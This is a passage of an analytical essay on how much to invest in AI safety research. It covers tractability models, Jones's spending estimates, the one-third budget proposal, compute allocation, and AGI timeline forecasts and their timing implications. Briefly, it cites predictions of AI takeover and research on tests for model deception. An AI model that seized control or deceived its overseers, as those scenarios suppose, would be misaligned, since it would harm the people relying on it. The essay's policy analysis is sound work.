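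The same formula partly supports the complaint that attention to AI is out of proportion to its stakes. If a funder can move people between problems, the best allocation makes kV/R equal for all of them, since otherwise moving someone to a problem with a higher kV/R would do more good. This means R should be proportional to kV. If k is equal, researchers should be divided in proportion to the stakes, so about 918 of the 1,010 researchers in the example would work on the larger problem and 92 on the smaller. Comparing attention with stakes is the right test if the problems are equally tractable and returns are logarithmic.

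The ranking can reverse if k differs between the problems. If the larger problem is 20 times as tractable as the smaller, with k = 0.2 against 0.01, one more researcher is worth 0.02 on the larger and 0.01 on the smaller. The next researcher should then go to the larger problem, even though it already has more researchers relative to its stakes. An extra researcher is worth the same on either problem when the larger is ten times as tractable. If k is zero, an extra researcher adds nothing, however important or neglected the problem is.

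How much k varies in practice is a matter of judgement. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling the resources might solve 10 to 100 per cent of an easy problem and only 1 per cent of a hard one. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defends a similar range, and says that anyone who favours a problem that looks worse on the other factors must believe that it is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the alternative. Stakes and existing effort can differ by far more than a factor of 100, so if the range is right, they will often decide the comparison. But controlling machines more capable than people is an unusual problem, and many sceptics of early safety research allege that nobody has a feasible plan for it.

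### Are returns really logarithmic?

Cotton-Barratt gives a theoretical reason and some evidence for logarithmic returns. In the model, a field contains many problems, some thousands of times harder than others, and a problem's difficulty is unrelated to the benefit of solving it. If researchers solve the easy problems first, each new group takes about ten times as much work as the last and yields roughly the same benefit. The evidence includes the number of new drugs approved in the United States, which rose roughly linearly over time while research spending grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, but other causes could too.

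The model is least reliable near the beginning of a field, and safety research is young. Cotton-Barratt mentions a study in which Roland Wagner-Döbler counted the first-rate contributors to various fields. Their number grew with the logarithm of all contributors in mature fields but with the square root in new ones. If the benefit in the example is kV√R, one more researcher is worth kV/(2√R), or about 1.6k for both problems, and the smaller problem's tenfold advantage disappears. Cotton-Barratt admits that the number of first-rate contributors is only a rough measure of progress, so this shows that the answer is sensitive to the choice of formula but doesn't settle which formula is right.

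*Against neglectedness* objects that the framework doesn't apply where work does little good until someone combines all of it at the end. Half a method for controlling a superhuman machine might be as useless as half a bridge. Extra people could then be worth more in a crowded field that is nearly finished than in an empty one.

Uncertainty about how hard the problem is partly answers this. Suppose someone thinks the work needed is as likely to be between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 10,000. Across that range, each tenfold increase in work adds the same probability of success. The expected benefit therefore grows logarithmically with the work done, even though the actual benefit will arrive all at once. Cotton-Barratt reaches the same result for a single problem of unknown difficulty. This argument fails if people know roughly how much work remains, but nobody claims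 to know this about AI safety.

The same formula gives a total once research has a price. If one unit of work costs c, people should keep adding work until kV/R falls to c, so the stakes would justify R = kV/c units of research. It is hard to find believable values for k and V.

### Jones's estimate

Jones tried to estimate such values in money. He models a typical person who divides income between consumption and spending that reduces the risk of extinction from AI. The risk comes all at once, at the end of about ten years, and if everyone survives, they enjoy the rest of their lives. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would if consumed.

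In symbols, let c be consumption, x spending on the risk and δ(x) the probability of extinction, which falls as x rises. Let V now stand for the value of future life and β for a discount on the future. The person chooses x to maximise u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where u is the well-being that consumption brings. The condition for the best choice is

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption, and the right side is the value of the risk reduction that dollar would buy.

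Jones rearranges this so that the ratio of spending to consumption is the product of three numbers. The first is the effectiveness of spending, or the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones suggests that this is at least 0.01. The second is the risk itself, which he takes to be 1 per cent. The third is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and consumption per person is about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption. The ratio is therefore 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or 1.8 per cent.

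For a fuller estimate, Jones assumes that the risk is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything and that spending can remove at most half of it. A whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, so it would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. He gives no weight to future generations. With these assumptions, the model puts the best spending at 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

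| Case | Best annual spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Risk arrives in 20 years, not 10 | 10.2 |
| People also value a future generation as large as the present one | 29.5 |

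Making spending more effective doesn't always raise the best amount to spend. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 per cent of the removable risk, the best amount is lower than in the baseline, because less money is enough to remove most of that risk.

The optimal spending in the model can also be zero, which happens when even the first dollar lowers the risk too little to be worth spending. Jones approximates this condition as ξ × T × W < 1, where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years, and W is the share of a year's GDP that people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk. The baseline values of 0.5, 10 and 0.6 give a product of 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the optimal spending would be zero. It would also be zero if the starting risk were 0.1 per cent.

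Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including risks from 0 to 2 per cent and periods from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent of runs and zero in 33.1 per cent. When he allowed risks up to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP and the share of runs in which optimal spending was zero fell to 12.8 per cent.

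### A problem with the figures

Jones's largest spending figures don't fit his own value of a life. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8 per cent of it for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. That would cut the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even removing all the risk that spending can remove would be worth only $50,000.

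The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in single years of consumption, but the spending in the model continues for ten years, so the model appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one. If the cost of all ten years is included, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. Spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person, and even if every dollar were as effective as the first, the reduction in risk would be worth only about $35,000. The simulations presumably have the same fault, since they use the same equations.

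This doesn't refute the case for spending, because the best amount depends heavily on the risk. With the same correction and a risk of 5 per cent instead of 1, the best spending in the model is about 8 per cent of GDP. The assumption about effectiveness matters just as much. Jones assumes that spending a full year of US GDP would remove only a quarter of the risk. Early research might reduce the risk more per dollar, if a few billion dollars could pay for the most promising ideas.

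A smaller budget is easier to defend. In the slides, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or about $100 billion. If a life is valued at $10 million, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to each American, or roughly $35 trillion in total. Spending $100 billion would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.003 percentage points, which is one part in 350 of a 1 per cent risk. Nobody can prove that research would achieve this, but justifying a sixth of GDP would require a much stronger assumption.

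Jones told Gilson that the right amount to spend is far more than people spend now, at least 1 per cent of GDP, or over $310 billion a year. The corrected arithmetic supports that minimum only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than in the baseline. Not all of the money would go to research. Jones also mentions slowing down and concentrating on narrow AI, for example in medicine, as ways to lower the risk. These have drawbacks, but they don't require more researchers.

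Jones compares the problem with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. The comparison shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid death, but it gives little guidance on how large the sacrifice should be. Jones doubts that the 4 per cent was optimal, and people in 2020 had better reason to think that staying at home would work than anyone has to think that AI research will.

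### Why a third?

Bengio and colleagues, a group of AI researchers, make a more specific proposal. They ask major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The group includes three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Insurance Journal (2023) reported the first version of the proposal on 24 October 2023, a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

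The paper contains no calculation of the fraction. In the sentence proposing it, Bengio and colleagues cite only Hendrycks and colleagues, who in their main text argue for more safety research and an early start but don't propose a share of the budget. The paper's other reasons are that the risks are large, that safety has received far less money than capabilities, and that bigger models won't solve the problems automatically. These reasons support a large increase, but they would support a quarter or a half just as well.

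Bengio and colleagues describe a third of the budget as comparable to funding for capabilities, but if the other two-thirds went to capabilities, safety would get half as much. With logarithmic returns, that split is right only if kV for safety is half of kV for capabilities. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility would probably give safety more, while someone who doubts that current research can prevent it would give less.

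The fraction also covers different things in different proposals. Bengio and colleagues include methods to reduce bias, tests for dangerous capabilities, and defences against misuse. In a joint statement in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, Chinese and Western scientists also ask leading developers for at least one third, but for AI safety alone. The longer list would probably need a larger budget than safety by itself, so one third looks more like a round number people could agree on than an estimate of need.

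Setting aside a fixed share of a company's budget for safety work can be useful, even if the share is just a round number. Outsiders can check it more easily than a promise to spend enough, and safety spending rises automatically when the company spends more on capabilities. But the amount of safety work needed doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the budget, and a company that has to meet a quota has an incentive to label ordinary product work as safety work.

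The effect also depends on where the resources come from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Extra computing power for safety can come from customers, who then get less service, or from capabilities research, which then goes more slowly. If, as Gan assumes, the speed of capabilities research varies with the square root of its computing power, moving a third of that power to safety would slow capabilities research by about 18 per cent. Safety researchers would then have more time as well as more computing power, but customers would wait longer for the benefits.

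In Gan's reference case, 50 per cent of computing goes to capabilities, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers. Customers then give up services worth 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the period of rapid progress, and most of the extra safety work comes early. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 51 per cent, or from 25 per cent to 14 per cent, depending on the starting assumption. Gan presents these figures as results of an assumed scenario, not estimates of the real risk. If safety research works as well as it does in the model, which is disputed, a safety share well below a third could matter a great deal.

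### Tiny probabilities of vast outcomes

Arguments from enormous stakes can be used to justify any project, if the person making them invents a large enough number. For example, someone might claim that a project has one chance in a trillion of saving a quadrillion lives, which multiplies out to a thousand lives. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary robber who has no weapon but promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over his wallet.

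The objection is sound against anyone who defends AI research only by multiplying a tiny probability by all the people who might ever live. It has much less force against Jones, who counts only people alive today and values their lives as government agencies do when they set safety rules. The stakes in his baseline are limited, so a small enough probability leads to no spending. He also starts from a 1 per cent risk, and people routinely insure against smaller risks.

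The case for funding research depends on whether the whole field has a fair chance of success, even though a single researcher's chance of making the difference is tiny. In 80,000 Hours' rough conversion of its scores, one extra person working on an extremely promising problem might lower existential risk by 0.001 per cent, though the organisation advises against putting weight on such figures. One engineer's contribution to air safety is also tiny, but airlines still need engineers. Small individual chances can add up to enough to justify funding a field, but they would not if thousands of researchers together had only one chance in a trillion.

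### Research before the systems exist

Another objection is that people can't make a machine safe before they know how it works. The safety research that Good called for in 1970 might have dealt with hand-written rules and been of little use for neural networks. In the formula, k is low while the systems are unknown, so a large V and a small R aren't enough to make the work worthwhile.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that late work also has a disadvantage, because unsafe decisions become part of the design. They cite a report for the US Defense Department which found that people make about 75 per cent of the most critical decisions for a system's safety early in its development. They also cite the Internet, which began as an academic tool without much thought for security and is still not fully protected after decades of patches. They add that people need time to find the flaws in safety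 methods. Alfred Kempe's nineteenth-century proof that four colours are enough for any map went unchallenged for years before someone found the mistake.

These examples show that an early start can help once the basic design is known. They are weaker evidence for starting before anyone has chosen a design, since the Defense Department's figure came from aircraft development, where engineers know what kind of machine they are building. Some questions will probably matter even if the design changes, such as how to tell whether a machine that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere. Research on those questions has a higher k than research on the details of a system that may never exist. How much of it to do now also depends on how soon human-level AI will arrive.

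### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

Safety research can also make AI more capable, and so bring forward the danger it is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues want models that cope with unusual situations, give accurate probabilities and make only claims they have grounds for. Customers want all of these too. A company that solves such problems can sell more and spend the revenue on larger models, so its safety research may improve its models but leave less time to make AI safe.

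The cost fits into the earlier formula. Suppose that one more unit of safety work brings human-level AI forward by t months, and that each month of lost preparation does harm L. The value of the work is then

kV/R − tL

The first term shrinks as the field grows, but the second may not. A small field can therefore do more good than harm even with an amount of acceleration that would make a large field harmful. A project can also change from good to bad as human-level AI approaches, if each remaining month of preparation becomes more valuable.

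Researchers can respond by choosing their topics. Hendrycks and colleagues say they focus on cases where greater capabilities are likely to make systems less safe, or where safety problems will get harder for other reasons. Bengio and colleagues similarly call for work on problems that more computing power won't solve. Tests for hidden dangerous abilities probably do less to speed up capabilities than methods that make models better at following instructions. The distinction isn't reliable, though, because a better understanding of how a model works could help engineers improve it in unexpected ways.

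The effect of safety research on capabilities also depends on whether the capability would have come anyway. If a company was about to develop the same method for commercial reasons, a safety researcher who gets there first may bring it forward by only a few weeks. The safety benefit is smaller too, because the company would have made the same improvement. Researchers who pick the most commercially useful safety topics therefore risk doing little good, even if they also do little harm.

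Acceleration also complicates any fixed quota. In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by committing to a constant share before learning how well safety research works, unless the research also advances capabilities. If it does, a rule that a third of the budget must go to safety could speed up the systems it was meant to restrain, especially if companies filled the quota with work they already wanted to do.

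The objection holds only if earlier human-level AI is worse. People who make the capabilities complaint would count the same acceleration as a benefit, so for them L is negative. This gives them a reason to support safety research they might otherwise have ignored, though they would pick the topics that cautious researchers avoid.

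## Does not knowing the arrival date justify waiting?

Nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, and some people conclude that research on its consequences can wait until the date is clearer. Whether they are right depends on how soon such AI might plausibly arrive and how long the research would take.

### Why nobody can name a date

People who forecast human-level AI can't learn from their mistakes the way weather forecasters do, by finding out the next day whether it rained. Human-level AI has never been built, and no other invention is similar enough to show how long it should take.

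Forecasters mostly extend trends in AI progress without knowing what point on those trends corresponds to AGI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), that even if this trend continues perfectly, nobody knows what task length corresponds to AGI. AI systems have also gone from weak to near-perfect scores on one benchmark after another, but nobody can tell from this how many abilities they still lack.

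It is also unclear what would count as arrival. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3 per cent said that AGI already exists, while 3.9 per cent said that nobody can build it. All of them had the same definition of AGI, a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. The poll is small (22.3 per cent is 23 people), but it shows that researchers with the same definition can disagree about whether AGI already exists. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French organisation SaferAI, thinks the term made more sense when AI systems could only play chess or Go.

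Forecasts also differ in whether they predict what machines could do or what they will actually do. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs from AI that actually does half of them. He gives only a 50 per cent chance that the gap between the two will be less than ten years. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore predict dates ten years apart.

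### How wording changes the answer

The largest known effect of question wording comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which covers 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when all occupations would be fully automatable. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for the first question and by 2116 for the second.

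An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, notes that earlier surveys had a similar gap. AI Impacts asked both questions again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The new dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, but think the different definitions and wording may contribute. Perhaps people who read "occupation" picture a surgeon or a priest and think of obstacles that "task" doesn't bring to mind.

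The gap is much smaller for early dates. The 2023 answers gave a 10 per cent chance that AI could do every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037. This matters for planning because the case for starting early depends mostly on the chance of early arrival. Both questions also describe AI that is more capable than human-level AI, which only has to be able to do most paid work and so should come before either event.

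AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. It asked some researchers for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for the probability that the event would happen by a given year. Someone with settled beliefs would give consistent answers to both, but few people have settled beliefs about what will happen by a year as distant as 2070.

The forecast date can also depend on how analysts combine the survey answers. Each researcher supplies only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps require judgement. Suppose that three researchers put the chance of arrival by 2045 at 95, 30 and 25 per cent. An analyst who takes the mean gets 50 per cent and would report 2045 as the group's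 date for an even chance of arrival, while one who takes the median gets 30 per cent and would report a later date.

### Were past forecasts too optimistic?

People who distrust these forecasts often say that experts have promised human-level AI within twenty years ever since the 1950s. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) read histories of the field and traced famous predictions to their sources.

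He found real optimism, mostly between 1956 and 1973. In 1967 Minsky wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Moravec later claimed that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1970 Good had moved his guess from 1978 to 1994, give or take ten years.

Other famous examples are weaker than they look. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work, some problem-solving and services that need face-to-face contact. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and there is good reason to believe him,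 because the article contains many errors, including a reference to "Ronald Turing".

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence of what was typical. Only 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent in more than 50. About three in four therefore expected a longer wait than the 20 years that experts are said to always predict, and those who said more than 50 years could still be right. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take between five and 500 years. Most early papers gave no date, and Muehlhauser suggests that doubters may have had less reason than enthusiasts to write about dates.

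After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive within a few decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems. Of the 65 published forecasts in a collection Muehlhauser examined, only three date from between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated trends in computing power.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed an earlier version of this collection in 2012 and found that over a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. A forecast in that range lets someone sound important without soon being proved wrong. But the forecasts are far from independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of 1990s futurists, or people whom a single interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. MIRI's contractors assembled the collection, and he thinks that people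 with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

Some of the doubters had good arguments. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the AI methods of the time in his report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser judged Dreyfus's criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and found that AI researchers had hardly replied. This is a reason to take critics of today's methods seriously. But such criticisms don't show when human-level AI will arrive, because a flaw in one method can't show how soon someone will find a better one.

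More recent forecasts have mostly moved earlier. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the 2024 answers. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18. A short-range forecast from 2026 also looks too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest software task that any AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. A model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May.

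This undermines the rule of adding decades to an expert's date for human-level AI just because the field's founders were too optimistic. It doesn't show that the new dates are right, because a whole field can overcorrect.

### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May. It defined AGI as a system that is on sale and can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked when over half the panel would agree that such a system exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises similar wording in earlier questions to the panel, because it asks panellists to forecast what other panellists will say rather than the event itself. A panellist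 might expect AGI in 2045 but expect the others to dispute whether it exists for five more years.

On Metaculus, a site where anyone can submit forecasts, the combined forecast of about 1,900 people in late July was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds the site's definition too strict because it requires skill in robotics, which currently lags behind, and too loose because it doesn't require AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific insights. The forecasters are also unusually interested in AI, which may bias them toward early dates.

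The following table compares these forecasts with those of Ord and Alexander. The answers to the AI Impacts survey were more than 18 months old when they were published.

| Who | What has to arrive | 50% chance by | Conditions and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI as defined above, in the view of most panellists | 2050 | If it comes before 2100, to which they give 80% |
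| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) | The same | 2047 | The same |
| AI Impacts survey, from Portfolio | Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | Answers from December 2024 |
| AI Impacts survey, from Portfolio | Every occupation automatable | 2098 | Answers from December 2024 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system, including robotics | 2032 | Forecast of July 2026 |
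| Ord, from *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* | AI able to take over the world and at least double the pace of science | 2038 | 80% range from about 3 years to over 100 |
| Alexander, from *My AI Opinions* | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 |

Differences in definition explain only some of the spread. The institute's experts and Alexander both ask about office work rather than manual work, but their dates are still 16 years apart. The real gap is wider, because the experts' date assumes that AGI will come this century. Including their 20 per cent chance that it won't moves the 50 per cent date from 2050 to about 2057.

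The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, show how quickly expectations can change. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI fully automating coding in 2027, the year the group considered most likely. In December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By January 2026, the group expected automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which cited The Guardian. In an August update, the group said its timelines had become slightly shorter. It published another update in November, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites as "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

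The November update followed a report by METR that led many people to expect AI sooner. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, then predicted very rapid progress, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at not far below 50 per cent. He also complained that the companies' own statements should have changed people's minds months earlier.

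A group that moves its forecast by years in both directions within twelve months may be responding sensibly to evidence, but its latest date isn't a safe basis for planning because the next one may be quite different.

### Does uncertainty favour waiting?

In 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, argued for leaving the problem alone, comparing worry about evil AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot. Stuart Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

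Russell's version fits AI better, since companies are spending heavily to build AGI and nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars. Ng's comparison also depends on a confident forecast. Overpopulation on Mars can wait because everyone knows it is far away, but anyone who says the arrival date of human-level AI is unknown can't also claim to know that it is far away.

Uncertainty about the arrival date usually makes early arrival more likely. Suppose two forecasters both choose 2050 as the middle date and their probabilities follow a bell curve. If the confident forecaster's standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 5 years, they give about a 0.1 per cent chance of arrival by 2035. An unsure forecaster with a standard deviation of 20 years gives about 23 per cent. The unsure forecaster also gives more weight to very late dates, but this doesn't offset the added risk of early arrival, because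 people who prepare too soon waste some work, while people who wait have nothing ready if human-level AI comes early.

In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people waiting for a clear sign that human-level AI is close will not get one. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Most people who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did so when they sat with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and can leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky expected no equivalent for AGI, so people would go on thinking, until very late, that it was too soon to act.

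The reaction to METR's report in November 2026 is some evidence against him, because a single publication changed many minds at once. But if the shortest forecasts are right, the report came about a year before human-level AI, which is enough time to stop a project or change a rule but too little to start a field of research.

### The best case for waiting

Ord set out a better argument for delay in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help, a problem he called "nearsightedness". Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may learn that another risk was more important, or another part of the same one. Mainstream researchers might have done the work anyway, or regulation might have been a better use of the time. Later researchers will know which systems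 people built and will have better tools to study them. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done straight away had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

This argument doesn't depend on confidence that AI is far away, but Ord did not conclude that people should do nothing. He described four reasons to do some kinds of work early:

- Course setting: if a field is heading in the wrong direction, it loses less by turning sooner.
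- Self-improvement: people and organisations have longer to use skills that they gain early.
- Growth: an early hour spent on recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of later work.
- Serial depth: some research has many stages, each of which must finish before the next can start.

He recommended that people spend the next decade mainly on the first three and leave most research on specific risks for the decades after that. He allowed exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was real, give the field academic credibility or help attract supporters.

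Ord based this advice on surveys that implied a wait of about 25 to 35 years, but his own median estimate in 2026 was only 12 years away. A shorter wait makes growth much less valuable. A community that grows by 20 per cent a year becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years, but only about 9 times as large in 12. By Ord's reasoning, the balance should therefore have shifted toward specific research.

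Nearsightedness is probably a smaller problem now too. Researchers in 2014 had to guess what kind of machine to study, while researchers in 2026 can experiment on the large language models that the companies hope to turn into AGI. But 52.4 per cent of respondents in the Cybernews poll thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and if they are right, some current research will concern the wrong machines.

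### A programme that takes 15 years

The experts' forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute makes it possible to put a number on the cost of waiting. If AGI comes before 2100, they give a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying by their 80 per cent chance that it comes this century gives 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. (This combines two separate medians, so it is only approximate.)

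Suppose that a research programme needs 15 years. If it starts in 2026, it finishes in 2041. Assuming that the probability rises evenly between the dates in the forecast, the chance that AGI comes first is

20 + (2/11) × 20 ≈ 24 per cent

If the programme starts in 2036 instead, it finishes in 2051, and the chance that AGI comes first is

40 + (1/15) × 20 ≈ 41 per cent

| Outcome | Start in 2026 | Start in 2036 |
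|---|---|---|
| AGI comes before the programme finishes | 24% | 41% |
| The programme finishes, then AGI comes by 2100 | 56% | 39% |
| No AGI before 2100 | 20% | 20% |

The programme is most useful in the second case, which becomes about a third less likely if people wait. To make up for this, the later programme would only have to be worth about 1.44 times as much as the earlier one (56/39). If Ord's tenfold estimate from 2014 still applied, waiting would be the better choice by far, even with a 41 per cent chance of being too late. So the probabilities alone don't rule out waiting. The decision depends on how much more useful research becomes in ten years, and nobody has measured this.

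The calculation slightly undervalues an early start because it treats an unfinished programme as worthless. If AGI came in 2039, researchers who started in 2026 would have 13 years of results, and those who waited would have three. Better tools would help the later group catch up, but they would have to finish in five years instead of 15 to be ready by 2041.

Alexander's earlier dates weaken the case for long research programmes and make it more harmful to delay short ones. On his forecast, AGI has about a 66 per cent chance of arriving before a 15-year programme that starts in 2026 can finish. That programme would probably be too late even without a delay, so someone who shares his view has reason to prefer shorter projects. A five-year project would have about a 61 per cent chance of finishing in time if it started in 2026, and about 34 per cent if it started in 2036.

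Slow work can still make sense for some people. In the 2026 interview, Ord estimated that the chance of AI arriving first might reduce the expected value of a five-year project by 20 or even 50 per cent, which would matter little if the project could do ten times as much good as a quicker one. He wanted different people to prepare for different dates, because no one person can prepare for all of them. Mowshowitz similarly considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case nothing happens in 2027.

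### Work that more people can't hurry

Extra money and staff can't always make up for lost time, which is a reason not to wait until human-level AI is close and then hire thousands of researchers. They can for jobs that divide easily, such as running the same test on many models, but not when each step depends on the last. Ord's example is a skyscraper, where builders can't begin one storey until they have built the one below.

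Suppose that a programme takes 15 years with its present staff, and that 9 of those years consist of steps that people must do in order. The other 6 years' work can be divided among any number of people. With n times as many staff, the programme takes

9 + 6/n years

Twice the staff would finish in 12 years and ten times the staff in 9.6. No number of people could finish in less than 9 years. Ten times the staff starting in 2036 would still finish more than four years later than the original team starting in 2026.

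Some safety research probably has this form. Researchers may have to find out how a model represents its goals before they can design a test for deception, and then use the test for some time before they know whether it misses cases. New researchers need training from experienced ones, and a young field has few of those. Organisations, treaties and careers in government also take years to build, partly because they depend on trust. Ord notes in the interview that even many copies of a very intelligent AI couldn't have experience of events that haven't happened yet, so automated researchers might not remove these delays.

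Nobody knows how much of safety research has to be done in sequence. Ord was least certain about this point in his 2014 essay, because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most. If safety research is similar, starting late with many more people would do little harm. If it requires a long chain of steps, the early steps are the worst ones to postpone, while tests that depend on the details of a future system can wait until someone builds it.

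## What share of AI research papers is about safety?

In recent years, between 2 and 8 per cent of AI papers have been about safety, depending on the year, which papers are counted and, above all, what counts as safety. Papers on the dangers specific to human-level AI are much rarer, at fewer than one in 2,000 by the strictest count.

### Dung beetles and human extinction

For *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, for "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". According to *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, he found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Bostrom thought it striking that existential risks, which threaten to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, got so little academic attention compared with less important topics.

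The comparison reveals little about AI, because human extinction has many possible causes. Bostrom also counted only the phrase "human extinction", which could easily miss work on the subject that uses other words. Good's 1965 paper, for example, uses the phrase "the survival of man".

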